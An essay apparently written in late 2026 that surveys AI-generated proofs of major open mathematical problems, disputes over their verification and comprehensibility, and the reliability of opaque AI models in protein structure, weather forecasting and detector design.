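In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and found that a suitable grid gives many such pairs. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved his conjecture about the answer by finding a better arrangement. Mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote the key parts as a shorter, more conventional proof (Marcus, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*). The model had combined known ideas from several fields (Understanding AI, *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*), which probably made the proof easier to absorb. People have since extended the result. In August OpenAI announced ten more results, listed in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

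On 8 September OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers use them every day, but mathematicians did not know whether they can break down, for instance by giving an infinite speed. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that somebody else had solved two Millennium problems.

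The paper came with a Lean proof that compiled without errors, so most mathematicians believe the result is correct, but they learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine and how the ideas might be useful elsewhere, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University hoped that insight into the problem would provide new tools for describing complicated flows such as turbulence, but the answer alone does not provide those tools.

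Buckmaster was not a neutral reader, because he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been close to a solution, also with the help of AI. He says OpenAI offered to make him a co-author if he dropped Alpöge, and he suspects the company knew about their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Buckmaster then rushed out his own preliminary results. He admits they are not well written either, but says the introduction at least contains all the key ideas.

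On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement on the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* summarises it as a warning that the race to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the aim had never been only to answer the question, but also to gain the understanding behind it. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians, which has no say in how fast the company pursues new results.

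On 6 October Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues posted a study online showing that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the verified proof existed only as code, and anyone who had spent weeks on the paper's 166 pages was studying an argument that no program had verified. The theorem is still probably true, because the Lean proof does not depend on the paper.

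### Hundreds of papers in one day

Also on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts online, covering 372 open problems. Most came from one model using a single standard prompt. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the model was instructed to find a full solution even if the problem was open. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model reported progress on roughly one in eleven.

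Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 per cent. They found that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean certificate, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. But the mathematician Melissa Lee, in an article that ACS (2026) republished, says that the three withdrawn papers contained an elementary error, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI had not checked them well enough.

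One of the most striking papers concerns the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function is zero only at points on one vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians knew that the zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, with Riemann's line at 1/2. Until October, they could exclude only a sliver at the strip's edges, which gets narrower farther up the strip. In 199 pages, the model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. This result is easier to verify than most of the others because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function already in Mathlib.

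Other papers are harder to assess. One 62-page manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. One such equation, y² = x³ − 2, has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The argument depends on two other new papers from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a reader who understood all 62 pages would still not know whether the result was true.

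### Learning to follow one proof

Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had been trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. OpenAI's release contained a proof, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns equations in which only the remainder after division by a number p matters. Suppose p is 5 and the equations are

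x₁ − x₂ = 1

x₂ − x₃ = 1

x₁ − x₃ = 3

Adding the first two gives x₁ − x₃ = 2, so no choice of values satisfies all three, although any two are easy to satisfy. If all the equations in a large system can hold together, finding a solution is also easy, because one can choose a value for one unknown and work out the others from it. The conjecture says that when only 99 per cent of the equations can hold together, and p is large enough, finding values that satisfy even 1 per cent is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than those from one of the main existing techniques is also NP-hard.

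Moshkovitz first read the proof on the evening of the release. Her husband quotes her messages to him in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). "It feels like something written by someone who’s on psychedelics," she wrote. Much of the proof was unclear or made no sense to her, it name-dropped a lot of earlier work, and she could not tell what the argument was meant to do. A lack of training can't explain this, because she knew the conjecture, the literature and the previous attempts as well as almost anyone.

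She then spent nearly all her time on it for several weeks, working with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. At the end of October she gave two talks on the proof in Berkeley, and on 4 November she gave a three-hour public lecture in Austin. In her abstract, which appears in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she offers a "mental map" of the proof. She considers the main innovation to be a new code, a way of writing down a solution with so much repetition that a checker who reads only a few places will probably notice an error. Earlier attempts had used two known codes, and she could explain exactly where each failed and how the new one avoids the problem. She also identified two smaller tricks that may be useful for other problems.

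The certificate contained none of this. After a month of work, Moshkovitz could explain the main idea, say why similar ideas had failed and suggest what to use elsewhere. That comes close to the definition of understanding used for other results. But she had not finished. Her lecture did not reach the soundness analysis, which shows that the equations cannot be satisfied when they are not supposed to be, and other experts were still writing more formal accounts.

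Understanding took much less time in another case. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that certain polynomials in many yes-or-no variables always have a variable that substantially influences their value. This implies that for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot be enormously faster than an ordinary one on most inputs, because the ordinary computer can look up the most influential variable, then the next, until the rest hardly matter. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained with an internal Claude model. Specialists had already gone through it, and four of them had written an exposition that Aaronson called beautiful. He had known about the proof for several weeks before the announcement. How long a proof remains obscure may therefore depend partly on whether the company gives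 someone time to explain it before publishing.

### The withheld Yang-Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. Hindustan Times describes the first as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture grew out of a question about how little area a turning needle can sweep out, and mathematicians had settled it only up to three dimensions. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the same manuscript as a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, a statement about waves. The two accounts are compatible, because mathematicians already knew that local smoothing implies Kakeya.

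The second result was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Hundreds of papers rely on this hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3SAT. The solver has to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis says that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time, as Aaronson reports, grows roughly like

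exp(n / √(log n))

This overturns the hypothesis, but the gain is modest at realistic sizes. For a million variables, √(log n) is about 3.7, so the exponent shrinks only to about 270,000, ignoring constants. OpenAI published the manuscript and asked a group, including the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis, to explain the result.

OpenAI handled the third result, on Yang-Mills theory, differently. Physicists use this framework to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it can be constructed rigorously, and that it has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI claimed a proof of existence, but gave the 1,147-page manuscript only to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called for its immediate release, according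 to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Its members had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, but they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the manuscript, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but did not expect it to change how physicists work. The proof built on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thought ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s.

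Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had not solved even the existence part of the problem. Mathematicians can sometimes show that a series of approximations must have some limit without finding out much about that limit. The official problem description calls this weak existence and excludes it unless the author also establishes properties such as the mass gap. Woit says that OpenAI's proof shows only weak existence. His objection does not depend on a mistake in the million lines, because he disputes what the theorem means, and only people who understand the problem can settle that.

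The committee released the manuscript in late November. Woit responded in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that its assessments mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims. He also objected to OpenAI's description of another part of the material as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. He pointed out that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to work. Woit had only looked through the manuscript and was hostile to the whole enterprise, but anyone with the right training can now check this specific point, which nobody outside the committee could do while the manuscript was secret.

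### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. There are about 1.84 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. OpenAI's October result showed that the standard estimate of this number is off by at most about 10²¹, and the Riemann hypothesis lowers that bound to about 10¹². Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files instead of an ordinary paper.

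The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The groups also exported the proof to a format that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files. They confirmed that the theorem was identical to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, to rule out a proof of a subtly easier conjecture. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

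This is about as thorough as verification gets, but the discoverer did not understand the whole proof either. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. By his account, he had directed the search for about six weeks and could no longer follow Claude's work near the end. The Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before the institute considers awarding the prize.

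A person reading ten lines a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 14 years to read 17 million lines. But Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the code to 300,000 lines, and by extreme measures to 76,000, which the same person could read in about three weeks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo circulated a draft explanation within two days of the announcement, and by early December some Fields medallists were beginning to understand the proof.

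Letovsky (2026) argues in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that this kind of compression is a large part of what makes a proof comprehensible. An AI system may have found one of many equivalent proofs, and a shorter version built from concepts that mathematicians already share would be easier to follow. He admits that size may not be the only criterion, and the 76,000-line version suggests that it isn't, since programmers who compress code as much as they can often make it less readable. Moshkovitz's work on Unique Games was also less about shortening the proof than about finding out which idea mattered and comparing it with the ideas that had failed.

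Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns two numbers that can be calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, too, the permanent has a plus wherever the determinant has a minus. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of an n × n table takes at least about exp(log^(4/3) n) operations, and that OpenAI's shows it takes at least about exp(log^(5/4) n). Both bounds exceed any fixed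 power of n when n is large enough, and Anthropic's is the stronger of the two.

### Mathematicians for and against

Mathematicians who welcome the results usually praise what they establish. Timothy Gowers called the disproof of Erdős's conjecture a milestone, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human would have received an instant Fields Medal for the October result on the zeta function. Others value the formal checking. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, but his argument eventually filled more than 500 pages and its status remained uncertain. A formal check confirmed it in November 2026, which Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University called huge, according to Quanta Magazine.

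Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of formal proof, does not think everyone has to follow everything. He told Live Science that in some papers with twenty authors, each understands one part and nobody understands the whole, "and that's fine". An extreme example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. No one had fully understood its tens of thousands of pages, but mathematicians relied on it anyway. In November the startup Axiom Math formalised it and found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 papers. But each part of a paper like those Buzzard describes has an author who can explain it, and nobody could do this for the whole of Alpöge's proof when he released it. Buzzard himself told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

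The critics mostly accept that the verified results are true. Maynard and the other Fields medallists object that the companies treat an answer as the goal. In his endorsement of the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which appears in *End of Civilization News*, Scholze wrote that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. He thinks about his own ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-written text. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics went further and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the group described the release of more than 700 files at once as a demonstration of power, not of scholarship. Tao shared the group's statement. He had earlier said that forcing AI systems to write formal proofs would in principle solve most of the problem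 of convincing but wrong arguments, but the group was complaining about a different problem.

Defector argues that mathematicians find new conjectures by struggling with old ones, so companies that settle old conjectures in bulk could use up the supply. Thurston's experience with foliations gives this some support, although it is only one case in one field. Other evidence from 2026 points the other way, since people extended the disproof of Erdős's conjecture and Moshkovitz found ideas in the proof of Unique Games that were worth reusing.

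Some of the people most directly affected have mixed feelings. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years in graduate school on a problem in quantum computing that OpenAI's model settled in August, and in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) he describes his complicated feelings about losing it to a machine. Aaronson was glad to learn that his conjecture with Ambainis was true and disappointed that people had not proved it first. He was also tired, and wondered when anyone would have time to digest all the new proofs.

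## AI models that work in the natural sciences without being understood

Scientists can check predictions about nature only by comparing them with observations. Each comparison covers a single case, so together they form a record of past performance. In mathematics, by contrast, nobody has to test a theorem on examples once Lean's kernel has accepted its proof.

A model with an error rate of 3 per cent would pass 100 tests in a row with probability

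0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that has passed 100 out of 100 tests probably errs less than about 3 per cent of the time, but only if the next cases come from the same population as the tests. A model could pass 100 tests on ordinary storms and fail on the first unusual one, a risk this estimate doesn't account for. The estimate's reliability therefore depends heavily on which cases scientists choose to test.

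### Protein structures that nobody had published

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take years. AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. The network compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein. Biologists knew this principle before AlphaFold, but they can't follow how the network combines many such clues into a shape.

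Researchers have tested programs of this kind every two years since 1994 in a competition called CASP. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have determined, or soon will, but have not published. The teams receive only the sequences and submit predicted structures, which independent assessors compare with the experimental ones. The teams can't look up the answers or choose proteins that suit their programs.

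The main score is the percentage of amino acids that a program places within a set distance of their true positions, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

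AlphaFold also rates its confidence at each position from 0 to 100. Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared its predictions directly with X-ray measurements of crystals and found that some parts were wrong even where the confidence was very high. The predictions differed from the experimental structures by a median of about 1 ångström, while two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differed by 0.6 ångström. The group recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

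AlphaFold's CASP score measures how well it predicted the final shapes of proteins. The score is no evidence about how proteins fold into those shapes, which a biologist may want to know. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* quotes the chemist Alan Fersht, who pointed out that working out how a protein folds is a different challenge from predicting its final structure.

### Changing the binding site

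AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts where a small molecule such as a drug attaches to a protein. In a test on 428 published structures that DeepMind had kept out of the training data, it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of the right position about three quarters of the time. It may have learned which forces hold a molecule in place, or that certain molecules usually sit in certain pockets. Either would give the right answer when a new structure resembles one in the training data.

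Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill of the University of Basel published a test in 2025 that separates the two. One of their examples was the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They changed the amino acids that hold ATP and asked AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs to predict the structure again:

- They replaced the amino acids around ATP with glycine, the smallest one, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place.
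- They replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
- They replaced them with amino acids of very different shape and chemistry.

The programs mostly kept putting ATP in the old pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. The team repeated the test on about a hundred proteins, and in more than half of the cases the programs predicted the structure as if nothing had been changed. Another Basel group, Peter Škrinjar and his colleagues, tested such programs on 2,600 recent structures and found that they were less accurate on structures that were less similar to those in the training data.

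Robert Wood had used the same reasoning on N-rays when he removed the prism and the experimenter still found the spectrum. Masters and his colleagues had a slightly weaker case because they did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory and relied on well-established chemistry for the claim that ATP would no longer bind in the same way. The programs also have to place the molecule somewhere, because they cannot output that it does not bind. Even so, a program that had learned the forces would be unlikely to leave ATP inside a pocket with no room for it.

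Ratti distinguishes two conditions for scientists' control over a tool: "tracking" requires the tool's behavior to respond to the standards of the discipline, and "tracing" requires that somebody be able to follow how it reached its result. The Basel teams could not trace how AlphaFold 3 reached its results, but they could check tracking by changing something that matters to a chemist and seeing whether the output changed.

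### How learned models came into weather forecasting

A conventional weather model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from the laws of physics. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. Most learned models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six or twelve hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Once trained, it runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a conventional model.

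In 2022 and 2023 NVIDIA, Huawei and DeepMind published learned weather models that could compete with the best conventional ones. DeepMind tested its GraphCast against ECMWF's main model on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time, and GraphCast was more accurate on about 90 per cent of them. ECMWF ran its own learned model alongside its conventional one for more than a year, then made it part of its official service in February 2025. The US weather agency NOAA introduced learned models in December 2025, and reported that one of them predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately than its predecessor but their strength less accurately.

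Most of the new models still rely partly on physics, because they start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based system has produced from observations. Their forecasts can also be checked against the actual weather within days, an advantage that few opaque models share.

### A hurricane stronger than any in the training data

Forecasters most need a warning before the rarest storms, but this daily record contains few or no examples of them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the data.

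The researchers used NVIDIA's FourCastNet, which they trained from scratch on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower, so for the first version the researchers removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, and a quarter of the data. They trained a second version on all the data. A third had as little data as the first but kept the strong cyclones, to test whether any failure came only from having less data. Two more versions lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin. They trained each version five times from different random weights, for 25 models in total, and tested them on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

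Winds in Hurricane Lee, one of the test storms, increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day in September 2023. The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts reached pressures below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The version trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 for all five days. It forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated an error. The results for all 20 test storms were similar. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm that was already very strong, the version trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken towards the pressures in its training data.

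The three versions were about equally good at predicting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong ones, so a forecaster could not have told from their usual scores which one would miss Hurricane Lee.

FourCastNet did better when strong cyclones were missing from only one ocean. The version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still forecast that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of 13 storms it did about as well as the version trained on all the data, presumably because it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures did not help, although they remained in every training set. They get their energy mainly from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. A forecaster therefore has to know what drives a storm, as well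 as its pressure, to judge whether the model was trained on similar ones.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a law of physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a cyclone nearly satisfy

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side balances it. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this law, and the version trained on all the data did no better than the one trained without strong cyclones. So FourCastNet could forecast strong storms reasonably well without obeying the law, and a physicist could not have told which version was going to fail by checking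 the forecasts against the law.

The experiment covered one fairly old model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to newer models because those models learn in the same way, but did not test this.

### The dispute over records in 2026

Other researchers have since compared newer models on real extremes, and their results seem to conflict. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that physics-based models predict record heat, cold and wind better than AI models do. It also cites Olivetti and Messori, who found that AI models do slightly better on the most extreme 5 per cent of heat and wind.

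Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that Zhang's comparison was unfair. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 °C. Developers often train AI models to minimize the average squared error. Such a model should forecast 35 °C, even though that is certain to be wrong. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible course of the weather, so it may well forecast 40 °C. That forecast will look better than 35 °C when a record occurs and worse when none does.

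Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome, using heat records over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble then predicted records considerably more often than they happened. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead measured how much information single forecasts carry about extremes, and also found that AI models did better in most settings.

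These results don't refute Sun and colleagues. Wessel and colleagues count a temperature as a record if it exceeds the highest value for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. A record on a January night in Leipzig may be an ordinary temperature in Rome, and the model's training data include plenty of weather from Rome. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for every region, so their model had no examples from elsewhere to learn from.

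*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that could be compared for 2025. However, it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the ensemble forecast more accurately. FGN's developers had trained it on ERA5, in which cyclones are too weak, and then adjusted it with better data. Its forecast winds nevertheless remained close to those in ERA5, so a known fault in the training data seems to have carried over to the model.

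### Detector designs that looked like a mess

A gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO in the United States splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long arms at right angles, and recombines them. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton, which slightly alters the recombined light. Mario Krenn, whose account of scientific understanding appeared earlier, worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari of the LIGO laboratory at Caltech to search for better detector layouts by computer, and they published the results in 2025.

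Their algorithm, Urania, starts from a large grid of mirrors, lasers and other parts with random settings, such as how much light each mirror reflects. A simulation calculates how sensitive the detector would be. The algorithm then changes all the settings slightly to improve the sensitivity, and repeats this many times from many starting points. The team collected 50 of the best designs in a public catalogue, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. In simulations, these designs outperform the best human plans for the next generation of detectors.

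Urania has learned nothing from data, and physicists understand every equation in the simulation, but they could not explain its output. Adhikari described the early designs as alien, with no sense of symmetry. The researchers removed parts that contributed nothing and spent months studying what was left. One design sent the light around an extra ring, three kilometres long, before it reached the sensor. They eventually traced the idea to theoretical work on reducing quantum noise, which Russian physicists had done decades earlier and nobody had tried out. Adhikari estimated that using it would have made LIGO 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive. The team has not explained all 50 designs, and it published the catalogue partly so that other physicists could try.

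Nobody has built any of these detectors, so the simulation is the only test they have passed. It is a demanding test because its equations describe existing detectors well. But if the simulation leaves out a source of noise, the search won't rule out designs that suffer from it, and may even select them. Krenn's group has better evidence for a smaller design. One of its programs, PyTheus, found a simpler way to link the quantum states of two particles that have never interacted. Krenn at first thought it had to be wrong, but in 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's group in Nanjing built the experiment and it worked.

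### Trust in a good record

Computational reliabilism, the view of Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, offers a general justification for using such tools. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person is justified in believing something if the belief comes from a process that gives true results most of the time.
2. People can have good reason to think that a computation is such a process without following its steps.
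3. So they can be justified in believing the results of an opaque computation.

Durán and Formanek name four kinds of evidence for the second step. Scientists can check the program against its specification and its results against measurements. They can vary the assumptions and see whether the results hold. They can also look at how similar programs have performed and draw on expert judgement.

AlphaFold has all of this for an ordinary protein with many known relatives. Learned weather models have an even longer record, which grows every day. Urania has almost no record, but a reliabilist can point to the simulation, which physicists have checked against real detectors. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone's article about AI in physics, the theorist David Sutherland takes a similar position. He says he cares more about whether others can reproduce a model's results than whether they can interpret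 it.

It is hard to say what the process is reliable at. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones is reliable for forecasting weather in general but not for forecasting Category 5 storms. Philosophers call this the generality problem, which arises because any process belongs to many general types, each with its own success rate. Reproducing the results would not have helped, since all five training runs of this version failed in the same way.

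The choice of score causes a similar problem. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the learned model GenCast was more accurate overall around cyclones than FourCastNet 3, but underestimated their peak winds by more at short and medium range. Which model has the better record depends on whether the user needs to know the general weather near the storm or the peak winds a roof must withstand.

Durán and Formanek can reply that expert judgement is one of their four kinds of evidence, and that an expert would not trust a model on cases unlike any in its record. This is a good reply, but to make that judgement the expert must understand something about the subject, even if she doesn't know how the network works. She has to know, for example, that a deep winter storm in the North Atlantic is a poor guide to a hurricane, or that a binding pocket full of phenylalanine has no room for ATP.

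### Opaque models as a source of ideas

Eamon Duede defends opaque models on different grounds. He holds that opacity does no harm when scientists test a model's suggestion independently. His view relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists may get an idea from anywhere, including a dream, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right.

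Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen, had spent about ten years trying to determine the structure of one protein. He had X-ray measurements but could not work out a shape that fitted them. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction, his group solved the structure in half an hour. The measurements were the evidence for the structure, and a wrong prediction would probably not have fitted them. Urania's designs also suit Duede's argument, because a physicist can calculate what the extra ring does without considering where it came from, and somebody can then build it.

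Particle physicists use some networks in the same way. Malone describes programs that learn what ordinary collisions look like at the Large Hadron Collider and flag those that look different. In 2024 the collider's ATLAS collaboration reported such a search, which found no significant departure from the accepted theory. If one ever finds such a departure, physicists will have to show by other means that the unusual collisions are real.

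Duede's argument does not justify relying on a weather forecast, because people act on the forecast before anyone can test it. A town has to prepare for a hurricane before it knows whether the hurricane will arrive. Forecasters can compare the forecast with a physics-based one, but if the two disagree, they still have to decide which to believe. The argument also covers only a few of AlphaFold's predictions. DeepMind has published more than 200 million, and experimenters have determined fewer than 300,000 structures in all. When a biologist uses one of the untested predictions without testing it herself, the prediction is her evidence. For large detectors, a test costs billions, so scientists need good reasons before they run it, and at that stage the reasons come from the simulation.

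A model can also do harm by losing information. The collider produces far more data than anyone can store, so physicists use neural networks to compress it, and approximate compression can lose details. Although later tests can expose a model's false suggestion, they can't recover details that nobody kept.

### Explaining a model after the fact

Scientists often try to find out afterwards what an opaque model relied on. Some methods mark the parts of an image that most affected the output, and others estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. In 2021 mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that describes it algebraically, from measurements of its geometry. Using a method of this kind, they found that three of the measurements mattered most. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby turned this into a conjecture, found counterexamples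 to their first version and proved a corrected one. Duede uses the case as an example because the proof does not depend on the network.

Few sciences can finish with a proof. A neuroscientist who learns that a network relied on a particular brain region may want to conclude that the region causes the illness. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that she cannot do so on this basis alone. They describe a chain:

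phenomenon ← model ← explanation

Each item to the right is an approximation of the one to its left. Their argument has four steps:

1. The model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. Checking this involves only outcomes.
2. The explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Checking this involves only the model.
3. A claim about what causes the phenomenon requires that the model work in the same way as the phenomenon, and neither check tests this.
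4. So a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not justify the claim, however good each of them is.

Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets well by modeling their paths as circles moving on other circles. Someone could describe every circle perfectly and still not learn why planets move.

The Transmitter's opinion article *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and his colleagues, who simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits with Newton's laws and trained a network on them. The network predicted later positions very accurately. When the researchers trained it further to give the gravitational forces, its answers made no sense and implied a different law of gravitation for each subset of the data. The network had apparently put together many rules that each worked for some orbits. A faithful explanation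 of the network would have described those rules, none of which was Newton's.

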